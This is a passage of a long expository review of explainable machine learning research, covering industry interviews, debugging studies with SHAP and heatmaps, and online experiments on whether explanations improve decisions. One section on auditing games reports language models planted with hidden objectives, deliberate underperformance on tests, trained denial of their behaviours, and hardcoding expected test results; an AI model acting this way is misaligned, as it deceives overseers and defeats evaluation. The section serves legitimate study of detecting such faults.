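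The heatmaps did reveal one fault. The company had used the smile detector's training images to train a model to detect raised cheeks, and this model also relied on the mouth. People who smile raise their cheeks, so the model could often get the right answer from the wrong part of the face. To guard against such shortcuts, Organisation B split drowsiness detection into parts. Separate black boxes detect closed eyes, yawns and other signs that experts consider important, and a simple model combines the results, so only the last step is easy to read. This partly follows Rudin's advice to use readable models in the first place.

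### An insurer whose explanations kept returning outliers

Organisation F, an insurer, came closest to explaining its model to the people it affected. It wanted to give drivers an example-based explanation of why their premium might go up, by showing them how it had priced similar drivers in the past. It chose the examples using influence functions, which estimate how much each case in the training data affected a given prediction. Over half of the organisations favoured this method for identifying influential cases, but only one had deployed it.

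The obvious way to measure a past driver's influence is to delete that driver, retrain the model and see what changes. With a large dataset this takes far too long, so influence functions use an approximation:

influence of z on x = − g(x) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here x is the current driver and z is a past one. The gradient g describes how the model's error on a driver changes as each model parameter changes. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The calculation was too slow for Organisation F to give drivers an answer in reasonable time.

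The results were a bigger problem than the speed. When the insurer let the calculation run, many of the most influential cases were outliers, drivers so unusual that they influenced the prediction for everybody. The formula helps to explain this, because a past driver whom the model fits badly tends to have a large g(z), which makes the product large for almost any x. In a model with only one parameter, ranking past drivers by the size of their influence would give the same order for every customer. Someone who asked about their premium would therefore have seen drivers nothing like them. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the method might be more useful for finding outliers.

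### Why explanations stayed inside the company

Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. When an explanation differed from what the experts believed, some organisations had a person review it before anyone else saw it. Such a difference is useful to an engineer because it may indicate a fault, but it could alarm a customer, and a company has little reason to send out explanations that its own experts find odd.

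Many of these differences come from spurious correlations, patterns in the data with no causal basis, such as the smile that indicated raised cheeks. If a model relies on such a pattern, an accurate explanation of it will sound wrong, because the pattern makes no sense as a reason. One chief scientist called finding causal factors "the holy grail of explainability", and many organisations said they would be keen to use causal explanations if they existed. Miller's review also suggests that recipients want causal explanations.

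Some explanations, such as influence functions and counterfactual explanations, took too long to compute while a customer waited. Counterfactual explanations were slow because it is hard to find a change that is both small and realistic. Organisation C, which used counterfactual explanations for Medicare applications, wanted to flag errors in people's forms and explain how to correct them. It let domain experts specify which changes were possible, and used the training data to steer the search towards realistic ones. Many existing methods simply return the closest case in the training data that had the other outcome.

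Three organisations raised concerns about privacy. A person who collects enough explanations can learn how the model works, or something about the data it was trained on. With example-based explanations, for instance, an insurer that shows a customer similar drivers is showing them other people's records.

The last obstacle was that organisations often did not know why they wanted an explanation. A research scientist said that explainability "was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and some organisations treated it as a formality. These organisations had no way of judging whether an explanation served its purpose, so a better algorithm would not have helped them much.

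### Three steps for organisations

Bhatt and colleagues recommend that organisations take three steps before they choose an explanation method. They should identify the stakeholders who will receive the explanation, ask each of them what they would need to know to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and find out what they want to do with the explanation. Some stakeholders will only read it, either to check the model or to learn the reason for a decision. Others will want to correct the model when it disagrees with them, so they will also need a way to send feedback. Once the organisation has settled these points, it should consult the stakeholders again.

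In the bank example, the second step would show the bank that an applicant who disputes a late payment needs a counterfactual rather than percentages. A risk analyst who thinks the model weights late payments too heavily would need a way to get the formula changed.

The steps are sensible, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test whether organisations that follow them produce better explanations. The second step depends on people knowing what would help them, which may not be the explanation they like best. The steps also do not settle what an organisation should do when two groups want incompatible things, for example when a customer asks to see similar cases and the people in those cases want privacy.

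### A workshop about people outside the company

After the interviews, the Partnership on AI helped hold a day-long workshop on explanations for people outside the organisations that build models. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society organisations. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports what the workshop's 33 participants from five countries discussed. Mixed groups first tried to agree on a definition of explainability, and participants then split up by field to discuss finance, healthcare, media and social services.

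The definitions differed, but all mentioned the situation in which people use the model, the people concerned, the goal of the explanation and the need to summarise. One policymaker found the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it was about exposing a model's inner workings with no clear objective. The participants concluded that designing a good explanation requires knowing where people will use it, and that they had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation worked. They wanted rigorous tests on people but knew of few examples.

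Several of their examples concern what people do after receiving an explanation. If a letting agency told rejected applicants why its software turned them down, brokers and experienced applicants would probably learn how to improve their next application, while people already at a disadvantage would go on being rejected. An explanation equally available to everyone could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. One participant suggested using simpler models whose explanations are easier to act on. The group thought counterfactual explanations about things that matter would be most useful for people without expertise.

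Acting on an explanation can also make a model less accurate. In one example, a model predicts that a patient is at high risk, and the explanation attributes much of the risk to weight. The patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which often accompanies excess weight but isn't one of the model's inputs, so the model now underestimates the risk. One patient doing this barely affects overall accuracy, but if a doctor makes weight loss a standard treatment, the model needs retraining.

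Participants also wanted people to be able to respond to the explanations they receive. For example, a government official who checks whether farmers comply with rules may lose trust in a model if they cannot override its prediction for a particular farm. At another organisation, language models had confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris, and the data scientists had no procedure for correcting this. Participants recommended showing clinicians how certain a prediction is as well as the reasons for it, especially for rare diseases, although many models produce unreliable confidence figures.

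Participants also described a lack of training. One said data scientists were aware of explainable machine learning but "clueless about how to use" it. Another, from a financial institution, said data scientists were not asking for training, because they would only deal with the subject when they had to. Participants thought a new profession might emerge between medicine and machine learning, whose members would explain a model's behaviour to clinicians.

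The workshop was about outsiders, but fifteen of the people who attended worked on developing models, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. Nobody took part as a patient, tenant or borrower, so the examples about rejected tenants and risky patients were professionals' guesses about how such people would react.

### What the sample can support

Most of the organisations in the second group of interviews were members of the Partnership on AI, which exists to work out good practice. They had probably thought about explanations more than the average company. If even they rarely showed explanations to affected people, others at the time were unlikely to do much better. The sample is less useful for estimating how common explanations were, because the organisations had a particular interest in the subject and about half were academic or non-profit.

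The study also relies on what people said about their own organisations. Executives and engineers may have described plans more readily than failures, although the accounts from the insurer and the driver-monitoring firm are frank. Bhatt and colleagues did not watch anyone use an explanation, and they interviewed people at the organisations rather than the loan officers' customers or the drivers. Some of the researchers had a stake in the methods. Organisation C, for example, used a faster version of a counterfactual method that two of them had helped to invent.

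The interviews are from 2019, before anyone was asking a chatbot to explain its answers. Most of the models they covered sorted loan files, pictures or short texts into categories.

### What later surveys found

Explanation methods have since become routine in at least one industry. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for the bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. The most popular were general rankings of features (72%) and Shapley values (64%). Even so, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI they had, largely because they had bought models from other companies. The regulators did not report who received the explanations, so it is unclear whether more of them reached customers.

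Companies also seem to adapt explanations to their audience more than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, reports that practitioners no longer just use SHAP and LIME unmodified, and increasingly highlight the features and outputs that matter most to their stakeholders. This is roughly what Bhatt and colleagues had asked for, though highlighting some features also means playing down others.

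For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on models that process text, ten of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Nearly all of them wanted explanations partly to justify a model's outputs to others or win their trust, while debugging came up less often. One said that clients such as doctors and patients feared models whose outputs were not explained. In Bhatt and colleagues' 2019 interviews, debugging had been the main use. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since Dhaini and colleagues asked about motives and Bhatt and colleagues asked who actually received the explanations.

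The obstacles had hardly changed. Eleven of the 15 considered their current methods insufficient. They complained about computing time, the lack of an agreed way to evaluate explanations, and explanations that made sense to them but not to their clients. Large language models had added a new difficulty, because the usual attribution methods take too much computation to run on models that large. SHAP and LIME were still the most popular methods.

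The closest recent equivalent to Bhatt and colleagues' table comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They asked 34 people who had used explanation methods about a recent project, and allowed more than one answer to most questions. Twenty-one had intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields and ten for non-experts. Fifteen said they found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. The same number did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had tested their explanations in a user study. Most still thought the explanations had helped them achieve their goals.

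The two figures, ten of 34 and none of eight, are not comparable. Only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry, and 24 were academics. They also reported whom the explanations were meant for rather than who received them. Technical people are still the most common audience, and it remains unclear how often explanations reach the people affected by a model's refusal, diagnosis or price.

Some explanations may reach affected people through an intermediary, as they did when customer support staff passed on Organisation A's percentages. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) draws on case studies to argue that employees with different expertise should interpret an explanation together, and that one of them should convey it to the people affected. An intermediary can answer follow-up questions, but has to understand the explanation first.

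Developers seem to do badly when they are given the task of writing explanations. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and Tjaden (2025) ran two experiments in which 194 developers, with no special training in explaining things to non-technical readers, designed explanations for a tool that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Many of the explanations contained technical errors or medical jargon, or ignored how a clinic works. The most common flaw was that they were written for other developers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that policies requiring explanations, even when enforced, are not enough to fix this without training, tools or other practical support.

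## Data scientists using explanations to find faults in models

If explanations help anyone find faults in models, they should help data scientists, who know how models work and can follow up a suspicion by running the model again. Data scientists are also the main recipients of explanations, according to Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, though they may struggle to write explanations for other people.

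Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this at a large technology company. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work and listed six common ones. They then built these problems into an exercise and watched eleven data scientists work through it.

### Six problems in a set of census data

The exercise used American census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To imitate badly handled missing values, Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model learned that people aged 38 were unusually likely to be high earners, and the plot for age showed a spike there.

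Five participants received SHAP plots of a black-box model. The other six worked with a generalised additive model, or GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. All had a printed tutorial and ten questions to answer, six of which were about the problems on the list.

| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed it (of 11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
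| Too few cases | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |
| Missing values | Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in blocks of 30 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but this overstates how much the plots helped, because people can doubt that a model from 1994 still works without seeing a plot. Participants noticed the four problems in the data itself in only 11 of 44 chances, even though the questions had named the affected inputs and Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion.

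Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The test was bound to agree, because it used the same altered data. The plots faithfully showed what the model had learned, but the participants took them as evidence that the model had learned something true.

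Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two others made little use of them, one after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its values. Everyone had a tool, so the exercise doesn't show how many problems people would have noticed without one.

### Plots with the names swapped

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. About half saw the real plots, and the rest saw plots with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

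The swapped labels made people less confident that the model was reasonable. But people who saw them were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice a suspicion, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, roughly two-thirds of respondents rated the model's readiness above the midpoint of the scale. One person who had seen swapped labels wrote that the charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model".

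Only 5.6% of the data scientists accurately described what the scores meant in a plot of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for a plot of the whole model. About half got the meaning wrong altogether, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. People who used the GAM read their plots more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, which supports Rudin's case for readable models.

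Experience helped a little. People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to read the plots better and to be warier of using the model, though one participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the swapped version. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) found more encouraging results: most of its ten practitioners successfully answered questions with a tool modelled on how people explain things to each other, although they struggled with some of the statistics behind it. The researchers recommend good tutorials even for experts, but Kaur and colleagues had also provided tutorials, and few of their participants seem to have absorbed them.

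One of the eleven data scientists in the exercise suggested another reason people miss faults: "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me".

### Faults that the user suspects and faults that nobody suspects

Julius Adebayo and colleagues have studied this difficulty with spurious signals, such as the message headers in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a model on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model relied on the backgrounds, and the heatmaps correctly highlighted them. In a separate test, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sold dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. Depending on the type of heatmap, the median rating was 3 or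 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants saw that the heatmaps for the background-reliant model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They paid little attention to the heatmaps when judging those models.

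A sky behind a bird is easy to see once a heatmap highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished model and has no idea what might be wrong with it. One of their experiments used X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to judge how mature the bones are. It had four steps:

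1. Add a signal to every training image in one category, here children before puberty. The signal was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.
2. Train one model on these images and another that does not rely on the signal.
3. Confirm the fault by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other categories. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% of them moved to "before puberty", and as sound if fewer than 10% did.
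4. Compare the explanations of the faulty and the sound model, for images with and without the signal.

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag can look at heatmaps of tagged X-rays, which should highlight only the tag if the model is faulty. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look only at ordinary X-rays. These have no tag to highlight, so the only possible warning is something odd elsewhere in the heatmap. Engineers may also get false alarms if heatmaps highlight the tag even for a model that ignores it.

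Adebayo and colleagues rated the similarity of images on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the faulty model and tagged X-rays, four types of heatmap scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. An engineer who suspected that the model relied on the tag could therefore have confirmed it. But the sound model's heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, so the engineer might also have wrongly concluded that the sound model relied on the tag. For the blurred background, the faulty model's heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so they failed even when the user knew what to look for.

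For X-rays without the tag, the researchers compared the faulty model's heatmaps with the sound model's. The similarity was 0.75 for one type of heatmap and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three. They conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal. The figures don't quite prove this, since 0.35 means that the two models' heatmaps looked rather different. In practice, though, an engineer has no second model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and offers more hope that some can help.

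Other kinds of explanation also depended on the user knowing what to look for. In a concept test, the user collects images that show a particular feature, such as a wrist bone or a hospital tag, and software calculates how strongly that feature pushes the model towards a category. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. When they tested only for bones, the faulty and the sound model looked alike. Example-based explanations could even be falsely reassuring. More of the most influential training images came from the correct category for the faulty model than for the sound one, which looks like a sign of a good model.

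### What 200 people decided

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely not recommended) to 5 (definitely recommended). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
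| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group with both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations were ineffective for everyone else, which seems slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4, while people with heatmaps or concept tests gave it a 3, a difference unlikely to be chance. These explanations made people hesitate, which might lead an engineer to investigate further. The influential training images did not help in this way, because participants who saw them gave the sound model a 3 as well.

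About half of the participants had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The results are therefore weaker evidence about professionals than Kaur and colleagues' results.

### Planted faults in language models

A developer looking for a fault in a language model has especially little idea what to look for, because the model can misbehave in countless ways and may do so only in certain conversations. Newer tools try to explain what is happening inside the model from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into features with short labels, such as "criticism of government". An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about the activations.

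Researchers often test such tools in auditing games, in which one team plants a fault and another tries to find it. Human investigators have had mixed results. In a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators had 160 hours of working time to examine five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the underperformers and wrongly flagging all three normal models. Software that looked for signs of deception in the activations flagged one of the underperformers but also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust it. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The most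 helpful method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see how much its test results improved.

With so few teams and models, games like these can't show how much each tool contributes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit the behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if one was right.

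By chatting alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tools used another language model to write a wide range of prompts and collected the responses, which raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. These tools did not look inside the model. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest quarter of the models. They made almost no difference for another quarter, and the agent did slightly worse with them on the remaining half, which had stronger training against confessing.

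One reason is that the tools produce false leads. A technique meant to make models more honest led them to report misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3% when it used this technique. The agent also missed good leads. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles.

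### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may also make these tools look better than they are. Training a fault into a model tends to leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for anything that seems out of place. Ordinary errors may leave no such traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected strange behaviour that nobody had planted.

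In one case, the language model Gemma was given a program containing a function called randomNum, with the parameters "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random whole number below "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names caused the mistake. When Karvonen and colleagues changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one.

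The researchers turned more than a thousand such experiments into questions for AI agents. Each agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in sentences.

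None of the tools improved the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results were similar with agents from three companies. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

The agents used what they saw, which sometimes helped them but misled them about as often. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between the two. The tool that writes sentences produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference.

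These experiments don't show whether people would do better than AI agents with the same tools. They also cover only behaviour that can be explained by editing the prompt. Developers most want to look inside a model when editing the prompt can't explain its behaviour, for example to find out whether it has detected that it is being tested without its output showing this.

### Explanations as a source of ideas

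Defenders of these tools often reply that an explanation can be useful without being reliable, because it only has to suggest a possible fault that the developer can then check in another way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give several examples of this use in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduced the tool that describes activations in sentences. They also report that AI agents equipped with the tool outperformed other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

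The clearest support comes from one of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this bias in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. Features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the model about AI policy, and the answers confirmed the bias. However, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with one of the tools that generate many prompts, which did not look inside the model.

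Kaur and colleagues' survey also found that participants who treated a strange plot as a reason to investigate further, rather than as an answer, tended to argue against using the model. But they were a minority, and the survey doesn't show whether the plots made them careful or they were careful already.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the defence. They took four examples in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool had suggested a cause, and described only the behaviour to two older language models. In one example, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language. Each older model made ten attempts per example, with five guesses in each attempt. The cause that the tool had suggested was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts. The test covered only four examples,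 and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a developer who could get the same ideas by asking a chatbot gains little from the tool.

The two groups disagree about which part of the work is hard. Sheshadri and colleagues think checking a hypothesis is easy and coming up with the right one is hard. Karvonen and colleagues think a good model can nearly always come up with the right hypothesis, and that the hard part is telling which of several plausible ones is correct. Both may be right about their own experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent was not told what kind of misbehaviour to look for, so a hint about where to look was useful. Karvonen and colleagues started with a specific strange answer and wanted to know its cause.

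For a developer in the second position, experiments on the model are probably a better use of time than explanations. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' full investigations covered ten to fifteen changes to the prompt, with 30 new answers for each change, and cost about two dollars in fees for the AI that ran it.

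## Online experiments on whether explained advice is followed more wisely

A developer who doubts an explanation can test it by running the model again, but someone deciding on a loan or an offer for a flat usually has to judge the AI's advice by looking at it. An explanation is supposed to make that judgment easier. Researchers have mostly tested this with online experiments, in which ordinary people do a short task for a few dollars. Professionals at their own work may behave differently, but online experiments can include thousands of people, and the researchers usually know the right answers to the task.

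### Apartment prices with the formula on show

Rudin's case for readable models suggests that people should make better decisions when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. What varied was the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction, which amounts to unexplained advice. The formula with two inputs was:

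price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000. The model with eight inputs was about equally accurate, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for typical apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

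The two-input formula helped people predict the model, and those who saw it made closer guesses than any other group. The eight-input formula seems to have confused people, since those who saw it were the worst at predicting the model, behind even the groups that saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more sensibly. On typical apartments, people would have done best to copy the model's prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people's estimates were off by $331,000 on average without a model and by $232,000 with one, while the model alone was off by $200,000. People who saw the two-input formula rated their confidence in the predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with an eight-input black box, but their estimates strayed about as far from the predictions.

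The last two apartments tested whether people noticed gross errors. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but the prediction was clearly far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the prediction than people who couldn't, even though they could see why it was too high.

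The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten, in case people had been unfamiliar with New York prices. All three results were the same as in the first experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. In their fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to depart further from the model's prediction, and among those who saw it, there was no longer a clear difference between people who were shown the formula and people who weren't. Warning people about an unusual case was therefore more useful than showing them the whole model. A real system would need a way to recognise unusual cases, such as a second model trained to detect them.

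These participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to study a formula carefully.

### An AI about as accurate as the people it advises

The apartment model was much more accurate than the people it advised, which was typical of early experiments. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Under these conditions, as in the used-car experiment, people can improve their score just by agreeing with the AI more often.

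Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the American law-school admission test. The AI's accuracy was 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law-school questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law-school questions. Participants earned more for each correct answer, and those judging reviews got a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

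One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence (its estimate of how likely it was to be right). Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a LIME feature attribution, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for whatever answer the AI had given. The researcher took the reasoning for right answers from the preparation book and made up equally well-written arguments for wrong ones.

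On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% in the main experiment and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%.

On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, opposite effects that are hidden in the averages. On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanations did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

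One version of the explanations replaced the AI's highlighted words with a sentence that a researcher had picked as the most convincing, and added a sentence for the opposite view when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw this version found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The group that saw the explanations was not significantly more accurate.

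In this experiment, plain advice was harder than usual for explanations to improve on, because it came with a confidence figure, which is much easier to use than an explanation. In a sample of 409 written comments, 90 participants mentioned using the figure, and some had a rule such as accepting any advice above 85%. An explanation might still add something to advice that has no confidence figure.

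### Mazes, and the effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort and risks of each option against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked, which takes no effort but risks a mistake. By this account, an explanation will reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than it would otherwise be, and if being right is worth the remaining effort. This differs from a common view that people are biased towards accepting advice and that the mere presence of an explanation makes the bias worse.

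This would account for Bansal and colleagues' results. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words couldn't save them much work. A law-school question is harder, but following a written argument about it is nearly as hard as answering it. In both cases, people have little to gain from using the explanation to check the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Most participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people alone were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

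| Comparison | Maze size | Effect on how often people followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted path instead of advice alone | Small and medium | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path instead of advice alone | Large | Less often |
| Written directions instead of advice alone | All | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium and large | Less often |
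| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Large | Less often |

The written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", contained the same information as the highlighted path, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In the large mazes, the highlighted path also made people's final answers more accurate than unexplained advice did, which is a rare result in this field.

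Making the errors more obvious helped further. When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it went through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice. With so few people, the true rate is probably not zero, but it is clearly low.

In the last experiment, 76 people could either solve a maze with the AI's advice alone for 100 credits or accept fewer credits to see an explanation as well. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So participants valued an explanation more when it saved them more effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected.

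Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to reduce over-reliance in medium mazes too, but it didn't. They suggest afterwards that these mazes may not have been hard enough. If researchers can't use the theory to predict how hard a task has to be, it is difficult to apply to a new one. The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, such as a path through a wall. A list of SHAP values has no equivalent, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to tell from such explanations whether a prediction is right.

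### Explanations that let people check the answer

The central argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations only describe how the AI arrived at it. Fok and Weld had both worked on the experiments with reviews and law-school questions.

They illustrate the difference with two explanations that both highlight part of a text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that says so. If the article is reliable, the person only has to read that sentence to verify the answer.

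In the other case, the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. It answers "positive" and highlights the opening, in which the reviewer is stunned by the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, and they may be what the AI relied on. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. A person has to read the whole review to find this out, and by then they no longer need the AI.

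Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three others, including Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people with the AI did outperform both, but advice and confidence without an explanation had the same effect. In the remaining five, including the mazes, the explanation allowed verification, and people with the AI outperformed both.

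The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation helped could have made them more likely to call it checkable. They also propose a test that would avoid this problem. In a maze with three exits, the AI names the nearest exit and draws the path to it. They predict that this will not help people, who would still have to find the other two paths to compare them. They predict that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help.

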